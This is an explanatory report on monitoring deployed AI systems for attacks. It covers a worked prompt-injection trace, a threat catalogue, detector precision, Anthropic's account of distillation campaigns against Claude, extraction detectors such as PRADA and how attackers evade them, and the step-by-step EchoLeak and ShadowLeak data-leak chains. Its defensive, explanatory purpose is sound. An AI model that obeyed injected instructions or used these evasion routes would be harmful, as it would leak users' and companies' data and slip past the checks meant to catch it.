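# Monitoring deployed machine learning systems and AI applications for attacks

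## What a deployed AI system records, and how an attack appears in the records

A deployed AI system is one or more trained models in real use, together with the data feeds, software, servers and applications around them. Examples include a bank's fraud model and a shop's customer service chatbot. Some organisations train and run their own models. Many others, called deployers, rent a model that a provider runs and build it into their own products or work. Either way, the running system produces measurements, logs and traces about itself, which engineers call telemetry. Security teams depend largely on this telemetry to tell whether someone is attacking, copying or misusing the system.

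Operators have long monitored software after release, mainly to check that the service is running. AI systems need broader monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort this monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Operational monitoring checks whether the system provides a consistent service across its infrastructure. Security monitoring checks whether the system is safe against attacks and misuse, and good operational results are not evidence that it is.

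### Five layers and their records

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides a deployed system into five layers. Each layer produces a different kind of record.

**Data preparation** collects, checks, joins and transforms the data before a model receives it. For a fraud model, this layer turns raw card payments into quantities such as the number of purchases in the last hour. Its records include row counts, the share of empty values, and each table's age and lineage, meaning which tables it came from.

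**Inference** is the stage that turns the prepared input into the model's output. The system can log the model's version, inputs and outputs, and how long each call took. For a language model, the inputs and outputs are whole prompts and answers, and the log also includes the number of tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill for text.

**Agent steps** exist only where a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request for other software to do something, such as read a file or send a message. The system records the sequence of calls, with the arguments and results of each.

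**Serving infrastructure** is the processors, networks and storage underneath. It yields processor load, network connections, log-ins, error counts and bills.

**The application** is where people or other programs use the output. Its records cover who requested the output, what they did with it, any complaints they made and the eventual outcome.

A problem can start in one layer and first appear in another. For example, a corrupted table in data preparation may first show up as a series of bad loans in the application, while every layer in between seems normal.

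Few organisations monitor the whole stack. None of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers monitoring at all five layers, and only eight cover four. The records that teams keep are often summaries. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. The teams tracked summary figures on their models' predictions in six of the seven sessions and summaries of the inputs in five, but kept a map of the data's lineage in only two. An average over a day's inputs can reveal a broken data feed, but it is much less useful for finding a single request in which somebody stole something.

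The records are also split among different companies. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information, and participants in their workshops complained that logging was scattered across distributed infrastructure. A provider can see the prompts that reach its model, but often not what the deployer's software did with the answers. The deployer can see its own tool calls, but not the activity of the provider's other customers, who may be receiving the same attack.

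### One request, followed through its trace

A trace is the linked record of every step taken to answer one request, from input through model calls and tool calls to output. Suppose a company's staff use an assistant that can read documents, search shared files and send email. An employee asks it to summarise a contract received from a supplier. The contract contains a passage, hidden from human readers, that tells any model reading it to find the company's price list and email it to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

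| Step | What happens | What a full trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application receives the question | The employee's identity, the time, a conversation identifier, the question |
| 2 | The assistant fetches the contract | The file's name and its source, here an outside supplier |
| 3 | First model call | All the text the model received, including the hidden passage, and its reply, which requests another search |
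| 4 | Tool call: search the shared files | The search terms, the price list returned, the permissions in force |
| 5 | Tool call: send an email | The recipient's address, the attachment, confirmation of delivery |
| 6 | Last model call | The finished summary, the token count, the duration |

The summary is accurate and the employee is satisfied. If the deployer keeps only the prompt (step 1) and the answer (step 6), an investigator will find a sensible question about a contract and a correct reply. The records will lack the hidden passage, the search that nobody asked for, the recipient's address and the permission that let the assistant open the price list. If the company learns months later that a competitor has its prices, nothing in the records will connect the loss to this request. Naveed and colleagues make the more general point that a log of final responses can hide loops, invalid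 arguments, half-finished tasks and unsafe actions that led to a correct answer.

With the full trace, an engineer could write a rule that flags any run in which the assistant reads an outside document and then sends something to an address the employee never mentioned. The rule needs steps 1, 2 and 5 joined under one identifier. If three systems logged those steps separately with no common key, someone would have to match the records by hand.

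Microsoft, which sells tools for this purpose, advises deployers to record the source of each piece of text that enters the model's context and how far the system trusts it, along with the tools invoked, their arguments and the permissions in effect. It also recommends a conversation identifier that lasts as long as the system's memory. An attacker can spread an attempt over many turns that each look harmless alone, and a trace that ends with a single answer would not show how those turns are connected.

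Keeping full traces puts sensitive data at risk. The trace above contains an employee's question, a supplier's contract and the price list, which an attacker could also steal from the log store. Workshop participants asked Rao and colleagues how anyone could review system logs while preserving privacy. Rao and colleagues also note that privacy commitments to business customers may stop a company from sharing its logs. These are good reasons to trim records, but a deployer that does so loses the evidence in steps 2 to 5.

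### Monitoring, observability and the healthy-looking victim

Monitoring, in the strict sense, means checking telemetry against expectations fixed in advance and raising an alert when it doesn't meet them. For example, an engineer might set an alert for when answers take longer than five seconds or when at least one request in a hundred ends in an error. Observability means having records detailed enough for an engineer to answer questions about the system that nobody thought of in advance, such as "Which other runs read a file from this supplier?" The engineer can answer that question only if somebody stored the sources in step 2.

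The theft of the price list broke neither of the engineer's limits. Every model call returned on time, the search succeeded and the mail server accepted the message. The attacker needed the system to work, since an assistant that crashed halfway would have sent nothing. Microsoft describes a similar case with two agents. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes its content back as trusted text, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Microsoft says the usual health metrics "stay green" throughout. Microsoft has a commercial interest in finding ordinary monitoring inadequate, but the sequence itself supports the claim, because no step fails and uptime and error counters therefore have nothing to register.

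Predictive models behave similarly. Leest and colleagues write that machine learning systems fail silently, through wrong decisions instead of crashes. A fraud model that a thief has learned to fool approves the thief's payment as quickly as any other. The error becomes apparent only when the cardholder disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later, and it appears in the application's records, not in the model's response times.

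Latency, errors and load are still worth monitoring. An attacker who runs their own work on a victim's servers uses processor time and money, and one who copies a model through its public interface has to send many queries. Microsoft therefore suggests that deployers establish a baseline of normal tool calls, retrieved documents and tokens, and set alerts for departures from it. These alerts would probably catch an agent that suddenly read a thousand files, but the price-list attack needed only one extra search and one email, which is well within normal daily variation.

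Departures from normal can also have innocent causes, such as a sales campaign, a change of season or a failed processing job that shifts a model's inputs. Leest and colleagues found that a team can't determine from either the source or the size of a shift whether it needs to intervene. Statistics can detect drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs compared with a reference period, but they can't establish whether an attacker caused it. Someone has to examine the detailed records to find out.

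### The main threats and where each might show

The table sets out eight threats. The last column names the record in which each might show, on the assumption that somebody keeps it.

| Threat | What happens | Layer | Record in which it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Inference | Stored inputs and scores; later outcomes that contradict them |
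| Data poisoning | An attacker plants data that a model will learn from, so as to change its behaviour | Data preparation | Source and change history of each data item |
| Prompt injection | A language model reads planted text and follows the attacker's instructions | Inference, agent steps | The full text the model received; tool calls nobody requested |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries | Inference | Volume and content of queries per account; links between accounts |
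| Stolen computing power | An intruder runs work on the victim's servers or model account | Serving infrastructure | Processor load, log-ins, token counts, bills |
| Malicious components | A model file or software package carries harmful code | Data preparation, serving infrastructure | Lists of installed versions; new processes and outgoing connections |
| Misuse | A user turns a working model to harmful ends | Inference, application | Prompts and answers, read across the user's whole history |
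| Agent exceeding its task | An agent takes steps beyond what its task allows, with or without an attacker | Agent steps, serving infrastructure | Tool calls set against permissions; network connections |

The common catalogue of such attacks is *ATLAS* (2026), which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2020. It lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it, and each technique is labelled as feasible, demonstrated or realised to show its maturity. Fourteen of the tactics correspond to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it, are specific to AI. Much of an attack on an AI system is therefore ordinary intrusion, and ordinary security logs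 remain relevant to it. ATT&CK also includes AI-focused techniques, some of which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists among the additions made in October 2026.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with a particular focus on agents and language models. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases. MITRE's logging advice fits the example above: deployers should record a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity.

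A catalogue of possible attacks is a poor guide to how often they happen. Of the thirteen ATLAS case studies numbered 19 to 31, ten are exercises by researchers and three are incidents involving unknown attackers. In one of these incidents, intruders used stolen credentials to reach language models in other companies' cloud accounts and set up a relay that could give criminals access. The security company Sysdig estimated that the attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for a single model. Its analysts worked from the cloud service's activity logs. Because the credentials were genuine, checking whether each caller had a valid key would not have detected the intrusion.

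Another incident shows why the choice of record matters. ReversingLabs, also a security company, found models carrying malware on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Hugging Face scanned uploads with a tool that had to read a whole file before it could check it. The attackers had corrupted their files so that the harmful code ran before the reading failed, and the scanner did not flag them. But the code also opened a connection to the attacker, which a server's network log can record.

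Other threats leave few records. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline. Someone who wants to evade a filter can build a substitute model, try thousands of altered inputs against it and send the real system only the one that works. The victim's log then contains a single unremarkable input. The alteration can be simple. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a book chapter from before 2025, mentions Islamic State operatives who blurred their logos to get past social media filters.

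Attackers can also poison training data long before a model is deployed. Many large training sets are lists of web addresses, and researchers whose work appears in ATLAS found that some of the domains on these lists had expired and were for sale. For ten popular datasets, they could have bought enough of these domains to replace part of the content with their own. A team could detect such a swap by comparing each downloaded item with a fingerprint stored when the list was made, but monitoring only the finished model does not allow this comparison.

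For the remaining rows, the difficulty lies more in interpreting the records than in making them. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers both copying a model and recovering its private training data through its query interface, and in both cases each of the attacker's queries is valid on its own. The research organisation RAND pairs continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs with prompt injection, manipulated inputs and attempts to overload a model. This pairing is reasonable, but whoever builds the detector still has to define what counts as unusual.

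### What an alert is worth

A detector is a rule, statistical test or model that labels an event as suspicious or not. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks, and it depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the detector.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests.

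precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the day's 10,094 alerts take about 840 hours, or the full shifts of 105 people. If the team can review only 500 a day and picks them at random, it will reach about five of the real attacks, which reduces recall from the detector's 95% to 5% for the whole process. The analysts will also have learned from experience that almost all alerts are false.

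Five minutes may well be too low an estimate. Leest and colleagues describe practitioners who match error flags across systems by hand, contact the teams that supplied the data and consult experts in the business before they can explain an alert. Those practitioners were looking for faults in data and models, and investigating an attacker who tries to blend in is unlikely to be quicker. Automatic blocking would spare the analysts this work, but it would also refuse 9,999 legitimate requests a day.

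Detecting every attack would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 100 false alerts and 95 true ones, so nearly half the alerts would be real. Adding a second, independent check with the original error rates, applied only to requests the first has flagged, would give a similar result, with about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. Assuming independence is optimistic when both checks use the same text, because an unusual but innocent request can cause a false alert in both.

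Richer records can also reduce false alerts. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million requests involve both an outside document and a message to an outside address, and that all 100 attacks are among them. The original detector, run on those requests alone, produces 95 true alerts and 99 false ones. The deployer needs the trace to rule out the other 990,000 requests, in which this particular theft could not have happened, because prompts and answers alone don't show which requests those are.

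The example also assumes that somebody knows there were 100 attacks, which nobody knows in live use. A team can work out its precision by reading its alerts, but the five missed attacks produce no alerts. The team can estimate recall only from test attacks it plants itself, or from losses discovered later by other means.

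## Copying a model through its public interface: the distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic, the American company that provides the Claude language models, announced in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had been copying Claude's abilities through its public interface. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

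The technique is called model extraction, or distillation when the collected answers are used to train another model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude without permission, under false identities and from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access.

The three companies operated on different scales. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which collected examples of programming and of tool use by agents. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, image understanding and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek sent just over 150,000, about 1% of the total. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions for another model to learn from. Others had Claude grade answers against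 a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour behaviour that scores well. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

### How ordinary one account can look

The 16 million exchanges average about 667 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven a day, which is plausible for anyone who uses a chatbot at work. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes later campaigns and gives the length of several, so readers can calculate a daily average for those.

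| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 667 | Unknown |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 267 | 13 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 2,823 | 282 |
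| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 857 | 857 |

Most of Anthropic's figures are rounded, so the averages are approximate. No sensible limit on volume would catch an account that sends six or 13 requests a day. Alibaba's average of 857 a day per account is about one every 100 seconds around the clock. That is a lot for one person typing questions, but a busy software developer might well reach it with a programming agent, which can call the model at every step of a task. Some accounts must have sent far more than the average. Moonshot's earlier campaign used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account.

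In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for heavy use relative to the subscription. These checks are suited to detecting another practice the agencies describe, in which a company buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among teams of developers. They would probably miss the accounts that Moonshot used to forward requests.

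Reading a single request doesn't help much either. Anthropic gives an example, modelled on prompts it saw repeatedly, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. A real analyst could have written it. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 of them, each account would have sent only 100 on average.

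### Linking the accounts

To see this pattern, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. The labs made that harder by using proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and resell access to them. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's interface and third-party cloud platforms, and they replace any account that Anthropic bans. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

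Several kinds of record can connect two accounts. Each has innocent explanations, and an attacker can avoid leaving each of them.

| Record | What links two accounts | Innocent explanation | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The same card | An employer pays for its staff | A virtual card for each account |
| Network address | Requests from one address | A shared office or university network | Residential proxies, which send requests through home connections |
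| Timing | Bursts that start and stop together | Scheduled jobs | Random delays |
| Prompt text | One template with small changes | An app that adds the same instructions to every user's request | Rewording, or forwarding real users' requests |

In DeepSeek's traffic, Anthropic found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns, as if somebody were dividing one stream of work among many accounts. Anthropic hasn't published how it combines such signals. A common method is to link any two accounts that share a signal and treat all connected accounts as one group. For example, if account A shares a payment card with B, B shares an address with C, and C sends the same template as D in the same minutes, all four fall into one group, even though A and D share no signal directly. The provider can then analyze the group's traffic as if a single customer had sent it.

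This method can wrongly merge two groups because of one false link. If C and B share only a university's address, the provider may link a student to a distillation campaign. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring two independent signals, or by giving more weight to signals that strangers rarely share, such as a card, than to a university's address, which thousands may share.

According to Anthropic, one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's campaign used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards, which remove much of the evidence that payments and addresses would otherwise provide. But Alibaba's software also added a fixed prompt to every request, instructing Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before it answered. A provider that stores prompts can search all its accounts for a repeated instruction like that.

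Linking accounts to one another doesn't identify the customer behind them. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared card or address may lead only to the reseller. Anthropic relied on further evidence to name the labs in February. It traced request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata fields it used, presumably because the labs would then remove them.

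A provider that suspects an account can block it, demand proof of identity or make the answers less useful. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. This risks harming honest customers, who can easily outnumber the attackers among flagged accounts, as in the earlier base-rate example. These customers may never notice slightly worse answers, whereas they would know if they were blocked and could complain. The agencies also report that the labs check answer quality to detect such countermeasures, and that their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

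### Earlier research on sequences of queries

Researchers were using the order and spacing of queries to look for extraction well before these campaigns. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) studied models that classify images, such as handwritten digits or traffic signs. They considered an attacker with few real images, who sent a small starting set to the model and trained a rough copy on the answers. The attacker used the copy to work out how to alter each image to learn the most from the next answer, then sent the altered images, retrained the copy and repeated the cycle.

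PRADA examines the queries of one client at a time:

1. The model assigns the new query to a class.
2. PRADA measures the distance from that query to stored earlier queries of the same predicted class and keeps the smallest. For images, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
3. Once it has more than 100 of these smallest distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
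4. It raises an alarm if the test score falls below a threshold, δ.

The score is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here the xᵢ are the distances, x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, x̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are constants derived from the values expected in a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit to a normal distribution. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances from honest clients to be distributed similarly. An attacker who alters images by a fixed step produces many nearly equal distances, which appear as a spike in the distribution.

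The results depended heavily on the threshold, δ. On handwritten digits, with δ at 0.96, Juuti and colleagues detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms from their simulated honest clients. On traffic signs, a δ of 0.87 also gave no false alarms but missed an attack of their own design, whose larger step produced distances like an honest client's. Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack, but PRADA then raised many false alarms on a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

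An attacker who knows the method can also add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. In one test, hiding 1,600 real queries took at least 14,274 dummy queries. Across all the attacks tested, hiding the real queries took three to ten times as many dummy queries, and simple ways of generating them failed.

Spreading the queries over several accounts is much easier. PRADA tests a client only after it has more than 100 distances, so 16 accounts could send 100 queries each, the same 1,600 in total, without being tested. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough clients can evade PRADA. The accounts that Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests averaged 56 exchanges, which is below the minimum. The February average of 667 is well above it, but PRADA would need a meaningful measure of distance between prompts and, because Claude returns text, a substitute for the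 predicted class.

A later method, KnockoffNets (2019), copies a model by sending it large numbers of unaltered natural images, which need not belong to the subject the model was trained on. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack by sending pictures of clothing to a model that recognises digits, and found PRADA insensitive to it. PRADA detects a spike caused by artificially spaced queries, which this kind of copying doesn't use.

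A second line of work looked for evasion attempts. An attacker who wants to fool a model but can't see inside it may send thousands of slightly different versions of one image to learn which changes affect the output. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argued that defenders should examine such sequences instead of judging each query alone. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains how the 2019 detector works. It keeps a buffer of recent queries, compares each new query with the k most similar ones in the buffer, and flags an attack if they are too close. It can't start until the buffer holds k queries, so with k at 50, an attacker could divide 5,000 queries evenly among 100 accounts and never trigger a comparison.

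A provider could keep one buffer for all its accounts, but it would then have to search many more queries and would find more harmless near-duplicates. Loosening the similarity threshold detects more attacks but also flags more legitimate queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) formalized this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of methods. Until then, designers had mostly chosen their thresholds by trial and error.

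Distillation prompts also vary more than the queries in an evasion attack, which needs near-copies of one input. A lab training a model wants thousands of different tasks. Its prompts may repeat the instructions around the tasks, as in the data-analyst prompt, but the tasks themselves differ. A provider can still analyse sequences of such prompts if it first links the accounts.

### Copying with real users' requests

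Prompt patterns are less useful for detecting distillation when real people write the prompts. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of programming tools, while Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them to Claude later. These prompts came from real customers, so they were as varied as any other customer traffic.

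The labs left more distinctive records when they tried to obtain Claude's reasoning, which the model writes before its answer. Anthropic withholds the raw text and returns a reference to it, called a thinking signature, which its system uses to retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into text. A provider that records where it issued each signature could in principle search for the same one in an unrelated session. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger attack. Claude rejected the vast majority of the test requests, but the sequence of requests was itself unusual.

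A lab can also obtain Claude's answers without sending the queries itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from data vendors. Apps and routing services between users and Claude had logged and sold them. The original conversations were ordinary use of those services and would look that way in Anthropic's records. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect training data.

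### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders can't check the accusations against them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and argued in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. After the US agencies accused six companies in September, none of the six immediately answered requests for comment, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

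China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice, including in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Fortune (2026) also questioned where theft ends and standard practice begins, and noted Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, mentions OpenAI's claim that Elon Musk admitted his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. These objections concern whether distillation is wrong and whether American companies are consistent about it, but they don't account for thousands of accounts with shared payment details and synchronised traffic.

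Other American providers reported similar activity. In February 2026, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek and others were using "obfuscated" distillation, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo also accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to evade detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Because its rivals reported similar activity, Anthropic probably did not invent its account, although the companies share a commercial interest and the government may have drawn on their data.

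The details are less certain than the general claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. They include GPT-5 among those models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025 and R1 came out early that year, so the dates can't all be right. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but the only attempts on Fable that Anthropic mentioned that same month were by Zhipu, which gave up.

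Anthropic's own totals have also changed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic told two senators in a letter that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges from April to June 2026. In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million from May to July. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba since the letter. Any total covers only the accounts the provider has found and linked.

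Metadata that matches an employee's profile is good evidence of who sent the requests, but it doesn't show what the company did with the answers, because training happens on the lab's own computers. Training is the most likely purpose of huge numbers of prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning in a fixed format. It is harder to judge from a provider's logs how much the resulting models gained, but Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

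### Who could have noticed, and when

Anthropic held the decisive records: account details, payments, network addresses and prompts. Cloud companies that resell Claude held some of the traffic data, which is one reason Anthropic now shares technical indicators with them and with other labs. A provider's records can still have gaps. In a separate case, Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers that hid their requests behind a zero-data-retention service, which means nobody stores the content.

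Anthropic appears to have noticed the campaigns itself, but it doesn't say when they began or how long detection took. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still under way and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The US agencies say DeepSeek was distilling American models by late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The industry had some warning in 2025, when, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek.

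After Anthropic detected and banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before it acts, so that it can remove them together. It can also require users to prove their identity, and its newest protections make Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

A deployer that had built its own product on Claude could have seen almost none of this. Its logs contain its own prompts and answers, but the campaigns ran through other customers' accounts, and Claude would have answered the deployer's requests as usual. An organisation that runs its own model and offers it to others is the provider, so it has to link activity across accounts itself.

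Companies that had built on Kimi were no better able to detect that Moonshot was forwarding their requests, because the answers they received were plausible and came under Kimi's name. Anthropic found live credentials and internal code from several Chinese companies in the forwarded requests.

The proxy services also used API keys, the passwords that let software call a model, stolen from legitimate companies. These deployers could have found the extra requests in their usage figures or bills. Those records would have shown that someone else was using the key, but not that the answers were training another company's model.

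## Instructions hidden in documents: EchoLeak and the poisoning of assistants' memories

Prompt injection works because a language model processes the user's request and any documents together as one body of text and can't reliably distinguish instructions from other content. In 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant disclose a company's data, though the attack has no known victims. In early 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were already using web links to plant lasting preferences in people's assistants.

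### How one email could leak a company's data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported a flaw in it to Microsoft. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and its entry in the public register of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the attack, which ran as follows:

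1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for the model but reads like a business message to a person, and it never mentions an assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. The email touches on many office topics, so Copilot's search is likely to retrieve it together with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has retrieved and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
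4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. In doing so, it sends the address, including the stolen data, to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content.
5. The Teams service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of where the instructions came from. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, adds that the user would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

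Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed an email that seemed to address a human. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of them belonged to Teams, which would fetch any web address.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and announced it on 11 June.

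Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports only that there is no evidence of malicious use. A search of incomplete logs can support only the second, weaker statement, and neither account explains what Microsoft searched.

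### What each step recorded

For each step, the table lists Microsoft's safeguard and the record the step should have left. The last two columns are inferred from the published attack, not taken from actual logs.

| Step | Safeguard | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Classifier for injected instructions | The email and the mail log | Customer |
| Copilot retrieves it with internal files | The employee's own access rights | Sources named in Copilot's audit record | Customer, through Microsoft |
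| The model writes its answer | Filter for outside links | The model's full input and answer | Microsoft |
| The browser requests the image | List of approved domains | A request to a Microsoft address | Customer |
| The Teams service contacts the attacker | None that Ravia mentions | A request to an outside server | Microsoft and the attacker |

The customer's records would have looked ordinary, because companies receive outside emails all day and a browser running Microsoft's software constantly contacts Microsoft. Only a web proxy that decrypts traffic would have recorded the full web address with the data in it. Microsoft was better placed to detect the attack because it could see both the model's answer and the request that left its Teams service.

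ShadowLeak, a related attack that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request could be missing from the user's browser and the customer's own devices, leaving the customer even less evidence. ShadowLeak also has no known victims.

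On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier. Microsoft completed a fix in August but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also covered the problem and the fix.

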